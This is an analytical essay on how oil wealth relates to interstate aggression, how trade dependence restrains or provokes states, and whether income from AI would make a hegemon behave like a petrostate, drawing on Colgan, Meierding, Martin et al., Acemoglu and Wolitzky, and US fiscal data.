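Colgan counts a country as a petrostate in any year when its net oil exports bring in at least 10 percent of GDP. He measures conflict by militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from naval standoffs to full-scale wars. The aggressor is the state trying to change the existing situation by force, whichever side fires first.

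Between 1945 and 2001, petrostates got into an average of 0.69 disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other states. They were the target 30 percent more often, but the aggressor 94 percent more often. This suggests that other countries' desire for oil doesn't explain most of the fighting, since one would then expect petrostates to stand out mainly as targets.

Until about 1970, petrostates were no more prone to conflict than other states. The timing fits the nationalization of oil industries in the 1970s, since a leader can't buy support with profits that foreign companies keep.

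To separate the effect of oil from that of revolution, Colgan classified 1,076 leaders and their governments in 170 countries. He called a government revolutionary if its leader came to power through armed force or a mass uprising and then made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, official ideology, or the relationship between religion and the state. Eighty-four governments qualified. His main model has this form:

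log(expected disputes started) = a + b₁·Revolutionary + b₂·Petrostate + b₃·(Revolutionary × Petrostate) + controls

The controls include population, income, democracy, the number of neighbors, region, and the time since the country's last dispute. The coefficient b₃ captures whether revolution has a larger effect in petrostates than elsewhere. The model gives these rates for an otherwise average country:

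| Type of state | Disputes started per year | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither revolutionary nor a petrostate | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Petrostate without a revolutionary government | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Revolutionary government, not a petrostate | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Petrostate with a revolutionary government | 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.67 |

Oil alone is therefore associated with no more aggression than usual, and perhaps slightly less. Revolution alone raises the rate at which states start disputes by almost half. If it raised the rate by the same proportion in petrostates, a revolutionary petrostate would start about 0.13 disputes a year, but the estimated rate is three times that.

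Libya under Muammar Gaddafi was far more aggressive than Kuwait, which had roughly the same population and at least as much oil and military hardware. Gaddafi, who seized power in 1969 and remade the country's institutions, fought four border wars with Chad and had armed disputes with Uganda, Sudan and the United States. He also supported insurgents and terrorists in at least thirty countries, though the dispute figures don't include this support. Many Libyans opposed these policies, yet he ruled for four decades, until the uprising of 2011.

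The conservative Gulf monarchies are contrasting cases that support the same point. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are thoroughly autocratic, but Hagerdal (2021) describes them as having mostly supported the status quo, started few disputes and stayed close to the United States. This description fits less well since the Saudi and Emirati intervention in Yemen in 2015 than it did in the period Colgan studied, which ended in 2001.

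### A result that may depend on one war

Revolutionary governments ran petrostates in only 125 country-years, many of them from a few countries. Colgan's result held when he dropped the important countries one at a time, compared each country only with itself over time, and used narrower definitions of revolution. He also found that petrostates had revolutionary governments in 15.8 percent of years, against 15.6 percent for other developing countries, so oil does not seem to produce the revolutions.

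Jang and Smith (2021), in *Pax Petrolica*, added a variable marking the eighteen country-years of the Iran–Iraq War and found that the distinct effect of revolutionary petrostates was no longer statistically significant. Dropping one country at a time would not have revealed this, because dropping Iraq leaves Iran's war years in the data and vice versa. Jang and Smith concluded that oil states are, if anything, more peaceful than others. Colgan (2021) responded to their critique in *Oil and War*.

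It is hard to decide whether to exclude the Iran–Iraq War. Two revolutionary petrostates fought for eight years with ruinous losses while both leaders stayed in office, as the theory predicts, so excluding the war removes some of the best evidence. But a pattern that disappears without one war is a weak basis for predictions about other countries. Colgan's account of how leaders survive their failures still seems plausible for Iraq, Iran and Libya, but his estimate that revolutionary petrostates are more than three times as aggressive as ordinary states deserves much less confidence.

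A simpler objection to the emphasis on oil is that revolutionary governments start more conflicts whether or not they have it. A New Security Beat review (2013) called it unfortunate that *Petro-Aggression* is presented mainly as a book about oil, since it is equally informative about revolutions.

### Higher prices and bolder governments

If oil money makes leaders bolder, they should be boldest when prices are high. Hendrix (2015), in *Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict*, tested this by reanalyzing data from Colgan and Jessica Weeks. High prices were associated with more disputes for petrostates but not for other states, and the increase came from petrostates starting disputes rather than being targeted more often.

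In a summary of an earlier version for the political science site Good Authority, Hendrix put the increase at 30 percent when oil sold for about $67 a barrel rather than $24. Above $77, oil exporters were significantly more prone to disputes than other countries. He suggests that exporters, besides having more revenue, may expect major powers to step in before a quarrel goes too far, because those powers want oil markets to stay calm.

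Later research found the opposite. In *Oil Prices and International Conflict*, Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) estimate that major oil producers start about half as many disputes when prices are high as when they are low. Each petrostate starts an estimated 0.012 disputes a year when the price is one standard deviation above average, and 0.025 when it is one standard deviation below. They also find that petrostates are more likely to target one another when prices are low. The explanations they consider include competition for a shrinking market and leaders' attempts to distract the public from hardship at home.

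Russia's behavior can support either side. *Do High Oil Prices Mean More International Conflict* (The American Interest, 2018) points out that oil was above $100 when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, but around $50 when it intervened in Syria in 2015. In Syria, Russia was probably responding to the danger that its ally would collapse and it would lose its Mediterranean bases. The statistical studies also point in opposite directions, so it would be unwise to assume that more rent simply means more aggression, and a sudden loss of rent may be dangerous too.

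### Why states rarely fight to seize oil

Governments seldom fight to get oil, though those that have oil money may use it to fight. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), Emily Meierding classified all 180 conflicts between states that took place in territory with oil between 1912 and 2010. She found no "classic oil war", her term for a major war that a country starts in order to take oil. Emma Ashford, who reviewed the book in *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), counted more than 85 percent of the conflicts as cases where oil was present but wasn't really a motive.

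The exceptions were mostly small or were part of larger wars. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the book's conclusion, Meierding counts fewer than twenty "oil spats", minor clashes that did not escalate. Germany and Japan fought for oilfields during the Second World War, but they were already at war for other reasons. Only Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 comes close to a war for oil. She argues that Saddam attacked because he believed the United States was determined to overthrow him and because he had run out of other ways to raise money.

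Her explanation is that the drawbacks of conquest outweigh the gains. Fighting can wreck the wells and pipelines that the attacker wants. Local people resist occupation, other countries retaliate, and oil companies are reluctant to invest in conquered territory. Almost any country can buy oil on the world market instead.

Ashford suspects that the invasion of Kuwait differs from a classic oil war only in Saddam's motives and caution. Colgan, reviewing the book in the same roundtable, accepts that oil has never been the only explanation for a war but points out that it can still be one of the causes. Meierding replies that she never denied this. They disagree less than it seems, since Colgan himself calls wars to own oil "relatively rare" and suggests that the invasion of Kuwait may have had as much to do with Iraq's oil as with Kuwait's. Saddam could seize Kuwait's oilfields, and Iraq's oil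 income made invading less risky for him. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), Colgan links between a quarter and a half of all interstate wars since 1973 to oil, but through eight mechanisms, including disputes over shipping routes and money for foreign insurgents.

The recent American intervention in Venezuela is a harder test of Meierding's argument. *Oil, Sovereignty, and Environmental Collapse* (Pohlman, 2026) recounts that on January 3, 2026, American forces removed President Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela and took him to New York to face drug and terrorism charges. President Trump announced that the United States would run the country for a time, and his officials said openly that they wanted control of its oil production. In *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, Meierding (2026) argues that the administration miscalculated the costs.

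She may be right about the costs, but they did not deter the United States, the most powerful state in the world. It was also the world's largest producer of crude oil, so it had no urgent need for Venezuela's. Hill (2026), in *Oil, Power, and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela*, reports that officials planned to use their control over the oil to shape policy in Caracas, put pressure on Cuba and lower prices. A state that has plenty of a resource can still want to control more of it because others need it.

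### Buying friends instead

Oil money can also pay for cooperation. Colgan notes that a petrostate can use "check-book diplomacy" or fund foreign insurgents instead of using its own army. A government with a low rate of armed disputes may therefore be getting its way by other means.

Aid from the Gulf states follows the oil price closely enough for economists to treat it as a natural experiment. In 2009, Eric Werker, Faisal Ahmed and Charles Cohen used changes in the price to study how aid from rich oil exporters affects poorer Muslim countries. They found that the recipients spent much of the aid on consumption, especially imported goods, and they could detect no effect on economic growth. This is poor value as development aid, but it may be better value politically, because a government that can keep shops stocked with imports has an easier time staying in power and a reason to stay on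 good terms with the donor.

Gulf money now often arrives as investment. An Abu Dhabi state fund, for example, bought a stretch of Egypt's coast in a $35 billion deal. The fund acquired valuable land, and a friendly government received foreign currency it was short of. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the price in such deals is paid for political friendship rather than land.

Venezuela's Petrocaribe program, which Chávez launched in 2005, made a similar offer to poorer neighbors. More than a dozen Caribbean and Central American governments could buy Venezuelan oil and pay for part of it over many years at low interest. Small islands were worth courting because each had the same vote as Brazil in the Organization of American States (OAS), the region's main diplomatic body. In 2017 an OAS resolution criticizing Maduro's government failed after several Petrocaribe members opposed it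 or abstained, though Jamaica, another member, voted for it. Cheap oil seems to have bought some governments' support, but a few may have opposed outside interference anyway.

The arrangement closely resembles the bargain that Gulf rulers have with their own citizens. Governments that receive money or cheap fuel from a ruler vote with him, host his bases or withhold criticism. He doesn't need what they or his own citizens produce. He pays these governments because they could cause him trouble, the same motive that Eibl and Hertog see behind generosity at home.

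However, foreign governments are less dependable clients than citizens. They can accept a better offer from a rival, and a donor that runs short of money can cut them off without risking riots at home. Because the payments go to governments, ordinary people may see little of them.

Buying foreign support can also harm other countries when the money finances attacks on them. Saudi Arabia helped pay for the 1973 war against Israel without joining the fighting, The American Interest notes, and Iran has used oil revenue to support Hamas and Hezbollah.

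### A rich hegemon with few people to answer to

Colgan's theory implies that if AI rents gave a hegemon's leaders enough money to keep their supporters loyal whatever happened abroad, they could take foreign risks that leaders elsewhere would have to avoid. Whether they took them would depend on what they wanted and who could stop them. Cautious leaders might behave like the Kuwaiti monarchy, but the money would make leaders more dangerous if they had come to power intending to overturn the existing order.

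Colgan argues that nonrevolutionary petrostates stay fairly peaceful partly because war would interrupt their exports. A hegemon that sells AI abroad would have the same reason for caution, because it could lose customers in a war. A self-sufficient hegemon would have a secure leadership and no export income to protect. No petrostate has ever been in that position, because Colgan defines petrostates as countries that live on exports. His low estimate for nonrevolutionary petrostates may therefore understate the risk of war from a self-sufficient hegemon.

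Domestic institutions affect this prediction. Where elections work, voters can punish a leader for a failed war even if the treasury is full. To escape that punishment, a leader would first have to weaken the elections, courts and legislature that could remove him, and oil has not, on average, weakened democracies that already existed. Autocracy alone does not seem to make a state aggressive. Once Colgan accounted for revolutionary governments, a country's democracy score no longer helped predict how many disputes it started.

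Who receives the money also matters. Colgan found no sign that minerals other than oil have the same effect on conflict, although his data contained only seven country-years with both a revolutionary government and large mineral revenues. He suggests that oil may be different because states usually own the industry. If private companies collect the profits from AI, a leader has to tax or seize those profits before using them to buy support, and the companies' owners may object to a war that would hurt their business.

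A hegemon with cautious leaders seems more likely to give other countries money or access to its AI than to attack them. This aid would go mainly to governments with something to offer or withhold, such as a vote, a military base or the ability to make trouble. If the hegemon's government were elected, it would have to defend the expense to voters who might prefer to keep the money. A ruler who answered to few people could be much more generous abroad, but could also end the aid overnight.

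## Whether needing other nations makes a powerful state treat them well

People who fear that a hegemon rich in AI would mistreat other nations assume that it treats them well now because it needs them. If needing other nations doesn't restrain it today, no longer needing them would change little. It might even treat them better, since powerful states have treated some people terribly because they wanted those people's labor or resources.

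### The case for commerce

Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that trade leads to peace because one nation has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Political scientists now usually frame the argument in terms of what a government would lose by going to war. Suppose a government values a border province at 10 and would lose 6 in the fighting. It would gain by invading, unless the war would also destroy trade worth 7.

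Many statistical studies have found less conflict between countries that trade more with each other. Katherine Barbieri found the opposite, but her tests did not control for distance, and neighbors both trade more and fight more than countries far apart.

Gartzke (2007) argued more broadly in *The Capitalist Peace* that economic development, free markets and similar interests make military disputes between states less likely, and that they explain the peace among democracies that other scholars credit to democracy itself. Development matters in his account partly because a rich country can usually buy what it wants more cheaply than it can conquer it. This only partly supports the idea that need produces restraint, because a country that finds conquest unprofitable will leave its neighbors alone whether or not it depends on them.

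Gartzke's claim about democracy is also open to doubt. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tested whether economic variables like his could explain the whole link between democracy and peace. In one set of tests, only financial openness in the 1980s met the conditions for explaining it. If democracy itself makes war less likely, a democratic hegemon that stopped trading would still have some reason to keep the peace, at least with other democracies.

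### Why trade with everyone else can raise the risk of war

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found in *Make Trade Not War?* that trade between two countries tends to keep the peace between them, while trade with the rest of the world makes them more likely to fight each other.

Their model begins with a dispute that both governments would be better off settling. Each knows more than the other about how its own country would fare in a war, so each has a reason to exaggerate its prospects in order to win concessions. Sometimes both hold out for too much and the talks fail. This is less likely when war would be very costly, because a settlement then leaves more to share. In their formula, the chance that a dispute escalates to war is:

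P(war) = 1 − (1/V²) × [σλ/(σ − 1) + τ₁B − (λ/(σ − 1) − τ₂)M]²

B is a country's imports from its opponent as a share of national income, and M is its imports from everyone else. War destroys a share λ of each side's productive capacity. It raises the cost of trading with the opponent by τ₁ and with other countries by τ₂. σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's, and V measures how uncertain each side is about the other's prospects. The part in square brackets is what the two countries would lose by fighting.

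Suppose war would destroy 10 percent of productive capacity and make trade with the opponent 30 percent more expensive, but leave other trade alone. Let σ be 8, a typical estimate. If a country's imports from its opponent equal 10 percent of its income and its imports from elsewhere equal 20 percent, the bracket comes to 0.141. If the shares are instead 2 and 28 percent, total imports are the same but the bracket comes to 0.116, so the loss from war is nearly a fifth smaller.

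Imports from the rest of the world act as insurance, because they keep arriving after war has damaged factories on both sides. This works only if other countries keep trading with the combatants, and they mostly do. Martin and colleagues estimated that a military conflict cuts trade between the two opponents by more than 35 percent and that recovery takes about 17 years. The combatants' imports from other countries fell by only around 5 percent, and their exports to those countries did not change significantly.

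The test of the main prediction used 223,788 yearly observations of pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. In 1,223 of these, the two countries had a military conflict, ranging from a show of force to a full war. Among bordering countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, doubling trade with each other relative to income was associated with about 8 percent lower odds of conflict, while doubling trade with everyone else was associated with about 20 percent higher odds.

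They then used a fuller version of the model to estimate how the growth of trade since 1970 had changed the risk for pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart:

| Trade levels assumed | Average chance of conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
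| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

On these figures, thirty years of globalization raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries by 21 percent. The effect shrank sharply with distance and almost vanished beyond 2,000 kilometers. Martin and colleagues could not test how globalization affects the risk of a world war, but they expect it to lower that risk, because two large blocs that trade heavily with each other have few outside partners to fall back on.

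The evidence that trade with other countries makes conflict between two countries more likely is stronger than the evidence that trade between the two makes it less likely. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with its own past, the effect of trade with the rest of the world remained, but the effect of trade between the two disappeared, which they attribute to poor records of trade between enemies. The effect reappeared when they looked only at changes in trade caused by something outside the pair's relationship, such as European tariff concessions to poor countries. This is a reasonable way to deal with the problem, but the evidence that trade between two countries reduces conflict remains weaker.

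The formula assumes two countries of equal size, so it must be adjusted for a hegemon. Between equals, replacing imports from the rest of the world with goods made at home makes war more damaging, because an enemy can destroy factories at home. A hegemon attacking a weak state on another continent faces little risk to its factories, so λ is close to zero and the formula leaves only the loss from disrupted trade. If the hegemon is self-sufficient, that loss is close to zero too. It would still spend money and lose soldiers in the war, but it would have little commercial reason to hold back. Self-sufficiency therefore looks most dangerous in a state that is also safe from attack.

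Some goods are also much harder to replace than the model allows. If everyone else's machines need a part that only one country makes, buying more machines from other countries doesn't protect against losing that part. Martin and colleagues accept that their result could reverse in such cases, so that a country would depend more on the maker of the part as its trade with others grew.

### Rubber in the Congo Free State

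Statistics on disputes between states leave out much of the worst treatment of weaker peoples, because many of the victims had no recognized state. From 1885 to 1908, King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. Demand for rubber soared in the 1890s as bicycles, and later cars, needed tires. The Congo's exports of wild rubber rose from a few hundred tons a year at the start of that decade to about 6,000 tons in 1901. Leopold badly needed Congolese labor, because collecting sap from vines scattered through the forest took a great deal of work.

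Few Congolese would have gathered rubber for what Leopold II's agents offered, so officials and private companies set quotas, often three or four kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. Soldiers held women hostage until the men delivered, and burned villages that resisted. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each cartridge fired, as proof that the soldier had not wasted it on hunting.

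Edmund Morel, who worked for a shipping company, noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mainly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the Congolese for what they produced, although the colony had a large trade surplus on paper.

Nobody had counted the population before Leopold's rule, so estimates of the death toll are very uncertain. The historian Adam Hochschild popularized an estimate that the population fell by about ten million, or roughly half, through killing, hunger, disease and a collapse in births. Other historians give much lower figures or decline to give any.

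Leopold depended on the villagers, but they had no safe way to refuse him. Many fled or rebelled, and soldiers hunted them down. They couldn't sell to anyone else, because the state had claimed the rubber on supposedly vacant land and shut out independent traders. An international campaign, with Morel as a leading figure, helped force Leopold to hand the colony to Belgium in 1908. Within a few years, plantations in Asia were producing rubber so cheaply that the price of wild rubber collapsed. Belgian officials kept using forced labor for other purposes, but the villagers probably benefited as the world came to need less of their rubber.

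### Why greater demand can lead to more coercion

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) gives a general explanation for cases like this. It models an employer who can threaten workers as well as pay them. The employer offers a worker a contract and at the same time decides how much to spend on "guns", the paper's term for means of coercion such as weapons, guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly judges. A worker who refuses the contract gets the life she could have elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do her before she escapes.

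If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, which determines the chance that the job succeeds. The employer pays her only if it does. The lowest wage that will persuade her to accept and to work as hard as he wants is:

Wage after success = payment for effort + outside option − threat

Each extra unit of threat saves the employer one unit of wages, but only when the job succeeds and he has to pay. If the chance of success is 50 percent, the extra threat saves him 0.5 units on average. If he pushes the worker hard enough to raise the chance to 80 percent, it saves him 0.8 units. An employer who wants more effort therefore has more to gain from coercion.

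This is why higher demand can make workers worse off. When the price of rubber rises, each successful job is worth more, so the employer wants more effort and buys more guns to hold down the cost. But better alternatives for the workers raise the wage he must pay, so he settles for less effort and has less use for threats. Higher productivity can also hurt workers. In a free market, a more productive employer tends to pay better, but in this model he uses more force and leaves his workers worse off.

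The distinction between demand and alternatives may resolve an old dispute among historians. Evsey Domar argued that slavery and serfdom should spread when workers are scarce and therefore valuable. This fits the Caribbean, where Europeans brought in slaves after the native population collapsed. But workers also became scarce in western Europe after the Black Death, and serfdom declined there, while in eastern Europe it grew harsher as the population fell.

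Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a shortage of workers increases coercion when it raises the price of what workers produce more than it improves their alternatives. Serfs in western Europe could leave for the towns, where workers were also in demand. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in eastern Europe the fall in population probably raised grain prices more than it improved the serfs' other options.

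The historical cases fit the model but do not prove it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite some statistical support from nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving their jobs. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found evidence that coercion there increased with the demand for labor.

A nation is harder to coerce than a worker with no wealth and no army, but the same reasoning can apply. A nation that refuses a hegemon's deal might turn to another customer or protector, or do without the deal. The hegemon can make refusal more painful by threatening sanctions, a blockade or invasion. A country whose only valuable asset is a mineral the hegemon wants could be in more danger when the mineral's price rises. The country would be safer if a rival power were also bidding.

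Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coercion mostly in low-skilled, physically demanding jobs. Workers have little reason to learn valuable skills if their employer will respond by coercing them harder, and force does not easily produce careful work. Leopold's soldiers could check rubber collectors' work by counting baskets, but they would have had much more trouble forcing engineers to design a better engine, because the engineers could quietly do the job badly.

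### What a state expects to need later

Leaders deciding whether to fight also have to consider their future trade. Realists, the political scientists who see international politics mainly as a struggle for security, regard dependence as a weakness. As Jack Snyder explains in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, they expect a dependent state to try to escape its dependence by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Those who think commerce brings peace expect such a state to protect its trade instead.

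Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that either can happen, depending on what leaders expect. If they expect trade to continue, they have a reason to keep the peace. If they expect to lose access to raw materials and markets, they have more reason to start a crisis. A simple version of his idea is:

Value of peace = p × gains from trade − (1 − p) × losses from a cutoff

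Suppose a country gains 10 from trade but would lose 15 if its suppliers cut it off. If it sees a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, the expected value of peace is 7.5. At 30 percent, the expected value falls to −7.5, although the country's trade today may be the same.

Japan in 1941 is the usual example. It bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Its dependence on American oil did not restrain it once its leaders stopped expecting to get any. But Japan was already at war in China, and the embargo was a response to its expansion, so trade expectations explain the timing of the attack better than they explain Japanese aggression as a whole.

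Copeland's distinction between present and future trade is less sharp than it sounds, because existing trade discourages war only if leaders expect to lose it by fighting. The older theory was therefore always partly about expectations. But present and expected trade lead to different predictions when a state knows that its needs will change. A hegemon might still import a great deal but expect its AI and machines to make nearly all of it at home within ten years. Its trade figures would look reassuring, but its leaders would already have less reason to sign a treaty that binds them for thirty years, or to protect a reputation that would mainly benefit them after they had stopped needing other nations.

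Japan feared a cutoff because it still needed oil, whereas an AI-rich hegemon would depend less on trade. If its gains from trade fell from 10 to 1 and its losses from a cutoff fell from 15 to 1, the value of peace in the formula would lie between −1 and 1, whatever p was, so trade would give it little reason either to keep the peace or to go to war.

The years before independence could be more dangerous. Other nations would see that their leverage was about to expire and might use it, perhaps by raising prices or demanding guarantees. The hegemon might then fear losing the few imports it still needed, as Japan did. A supplier that threatened to withhold them could win a lasting agreement or provoke an attack, and Copeland's theory does not predict which.

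### Being needed and being able to refuse

Needing another nation restrains a powerful state only when the other nation can withhold what the state needs. Otherwise, the need gives the state a reason to exploit it. Leopold II needed the Congolese at least as much as medieval kings needed their merchants, but the merchants could hide their silver or move it abroad.

A weaker state's refusal to sell can work if the state has another buyer, can live without the sale, or controls something that loses its value when taken by force, such as the skill of a workforce. Even if the weaker state is the more dependent side, its threat to refuse may be credible if refusal would hurt the hegemon enough and the hegemon couldn't prevent it. But the threat means little if the hegemon can send troops to take the thing for less than it would cost to buy.

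This changes the analogy with taxpayers. In the earlier example, a king needed 100 but could take only 60 by force, and his subjects lost their leverage when a mine supplied the rest. They would also have lost it if a more effective army of tax collectors had let him seize the full 100. He would have needed his subjects as much as before, but he would have had no reason to offer them a parliament.

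Peasants can't easily hide or move their land, which may help explain John Waterbury's observation that harsh taxes in the Middle East led to revolts instead of demands for representation. If rulers could collect most of what they wanted by force, taxpayers had little leverage to begin with, so oil reduced it by less than the standard account implies.

Trade can also weaken the ties between groups inside a country. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Civil Wars and International Trade*, found that foreign trade can discourage civil war when fighting would put that trade at risk, but it can also replace trade within the country, leaving people with less to lose by fighting their compatriots. They concluded that openness to trade may prevent the most destructive civil wars while making smaller ones more likely.

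If a hegemon stopped needing other nations, the effect on them would depend on how it had been getting what it needed. Countries that now win concessions by supplying something they could withhold would lose leverage, as taxpayers do when a ruler finds oil, but countries that the hegemon now coerces for their labor or minerals might be better off.

A country's government may be able to stop its engineers from working for the hegemon but be unable to defend a mine near the coast. If AI replaced the engineers before it removed the need for the mine's ore, the hegemon would need the country less overall. However, it would also lose its best reason for restraint, while the ore would remain its best reason for using force.

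## Whether income from AI would work like income from oil

Kuwait's government owns its oil, sells it to foreigners who have few substitutes, and keeps the profit, so it doesn't need to tax Kuwaitis or promise much to its customers' governments. AI income in the United States, home of the leading developers, differs in most of these respects. Private companies earn it, competitors can undercut them, and their data centers depend on imported parts. American AI may still give Washington influence abroad, because a government can cut off a company's foreign customers without owning the company.

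### Two kinds of AI-rich hegemon

An AI-selling hegemon earns much of its income by selling AI services to foreigners and spends the money on things it doesn't make. Suppose its national income is 100, and 30 comes from foreign customers and pays for imports of the same value. If the customers leave, it has to import less or find something else to sell. A self-sufficient hegemon wants 100 worth of goods and services and uses AI and machines to produce 98 of it at home. It may export very little even if the whole world wants its AI, because it has little use for what foreigners could offer in exchange.

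The evidence from oil states applies almost entirely to a hegemon that sells AI, because Ross and Voeten, like Colgan, studied the effects of exporting oil. A country that produces oil only for its own use doesn't show how a self-sufficient hegemon would behave either, because it still needs other nations for almost everything else.

If the analogy with oil holds, a hegemon that sells AI would keep trading while avoiding foreign courts and binding rules. Predictions about a self-sufficient hegemon rest on reasoning alone. A state could also become self-sufficient over time, selling AI abroad for some years while it builds the factories to replace its imports.

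### How far the United States is from living on AI

Andersen and Ross argue that oil became politically harmful only once governments took the profits from foreign companies. The US government owns neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the two developers with the highest-scoring models, and gets its share of their income mainly through taxes. Korinek and Lockwood estimate in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. Their figure includes payroll taxes and roughly four-fifths of individual income tax, which falls mostly on wages and retirement income.

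More recent figures support the same conclusion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) lists $1,748 billion in payroll taxes and $2,656 billion in individual income taxes for fiscal 2025. The payroll taxes plus four-fifths of the individual income taxes make up 74 percent of that year's $5,235 billion in receipts. Receipts rose to $5.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, and *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) attributes much of the rise to income and payroll taxes.

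The available revenue figures for the two developers are unaudited. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single unnamed source. Both figures project recent sales over a full year, so the companies may not have earned that much in any twelve-month period. For illustration, the last row of the table assumes that 30 percent of the revenue is profit, taxed at the ordinary federal rate of 21 percent.

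| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of federal receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal receipts, fiscal 2026 | 5,400 | 100% |
| Portion from taxing people's work (about three quarters) | 4,050 | 75% |
| OpenAI's revenue (unaudited) | 70 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's revenue (unaudited) | 65 | 1.2% |
| Both companies' revenue together | 135 | 2.5% |
| Tax on both if 30 percent of revenue were profit | 8.5 | 0.2% |

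If the government took all of the two companies' revenue, leaving nothing for chips, electricity or staff, it would replace about one-thirtieth of what it collects from taxes on work, or cover about six weeks of interest on the federal debt. Customs duties alone raised $195 billion in fiscal 2025. At the ordinary tax rate, the companies would supply a little more than half a day's federal receipts. Iraq's government, by contrast, gets almost all its revenue from oil.

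Chipmakers may be earning more of the profit than developers are. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to late July 2026, according to Fortune. Four such quarters would bring in $385 billion. Adding the developers' revenue gives $520 billion, or just under 10 percent of federal receipts. This total counts some money twice, because part of what developers spend on computing goes to Nvidia.

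These comparisons could soon be outdated. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at just over $20 billion in 2025, so if Axios's figure is right, that revenue has more than tripled since. If the two developers' combined revenue doubled five times, it would exceed what the government now collects in taxes on work. But the government would still have to collect the money, and a company's revenue can multiply without its taxable profit doing the same.

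### Why growth from AI may not enrich the treasury

When a government strikes oil, it gains a new source of income and usually keeps its old ones. AI could create a new source while shrinking the largest existing one. In Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, the authors model this for the European Union, where most countries tax labor more heavily than capital. They measure the deficit before interest payments, with every term a share of the economy:

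Deficit = public services − (labor tax rate × labor share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − consumption taxes − other net revenue

Suppose a country taxes labor income at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent. If workers earn 60 percent of national income, the two taxes raise 32 percent of it. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 55 percent, and the taxes raise 31 percent. If the economy has grown from 100 to 112 in the meantime, revenue has still risen from 32 to nearly 35. But the deficit widens if government spending grows as fast as the economy.

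In the main scenario for the EU, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, each automated task at first costs 20 percent less, and the economy grows by 12 percent. If public services expand in line with what people want, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point, almost entirely because of lost taxes on labor. If the government instead provides exactly the same services as before, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Whether the deficit rises or falls therefore depends on voters' demands as well as on technology.

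The result is worse for a country whose machines belong to foreigners. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreign investors supply all the new capital, budget pressure rises even when services stay fixed. The country can't collect consumption taxes on profits that go abroad, and it may also lose capital taxes if the owners pay tax where they live. A European country that buys its AI from American companies could lose part of its tax base this way, while the United States could tax the owners itself.

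The model describes Europe rather than the United States. It also assumes competitive private markets, so its main scenarios include no AI rents. Some economists also doubt that the labor tax base will shrink much. The think tank ITIF (2026) expects most workers displaced by AI to move into other jobs, as they did after earlier technological changes. If so, the United States would still rely mainly on taxing workers, and the comparison with Kuwait would not hold.

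If labor income does shrink, the government will need to tax something else. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that AI capital is too small and too mobile to raise much tax revenue, and that taxing it would reduce investment and eventually wages. Korinek and Lockwood also advise against taxing chips and robots for now. They prefer taxes on consumption and on rents, which may include monopoly profits in AI. A company that earns far more than it needs to stay in business has little reason to close if the government taxes part of the excess.

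How much a government could raise from AI depends on how much of the income is rent. If competition keeps prices close to costs, the government can tax little without driving away investment. If one or two companies can charge far more than their costs, the government can take a large share, and foreign buyers would have no one else to buy from. A lack of competition would therefore make AI resemble oil as a source of both public money and influence abroad.

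Companies can also put off the tax by investing. Federal corporate tax receipts fell by 15 percent in fiscal 2025, which CBO partly attributes to a new law that allowed larger deductions for investment. Korinek and Lockwood describe an extreme case in which AI systems run companies and put nearly all the surplus into more data centers and power plants. Such an economy could grow enormously while its companies reported little profit and paid little tax.

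Korinek and Lockwood suggest that sovereign wealth funds could buy shares in AI companies, so that the public's income would rise automatically if AI succeeded. This would be the shortest route from a tax state to a rentier state. Norway's experience suggests that an elected parliament can control this money. In a country with weaker institutions, however, the money would give leaders an independent income, which Colgan believes protects them from the consequences of a failed war.

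### Whether buyers can switch

Buyers of AI have more choice than oil importers do. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a range of tests, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. The Chinese company Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3, and anyone can download that model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and run it on their own machines.

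Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic holds down prices, and with them the rents that a government could tax. It does much less to protect a foreign country from the US government, which can restrict both companies at once. For that protection, the country needs a supplier beyond American control, such as Xiaomi. Oil importers are likewise safer when the wells that supply them belong to several governments rather than one.

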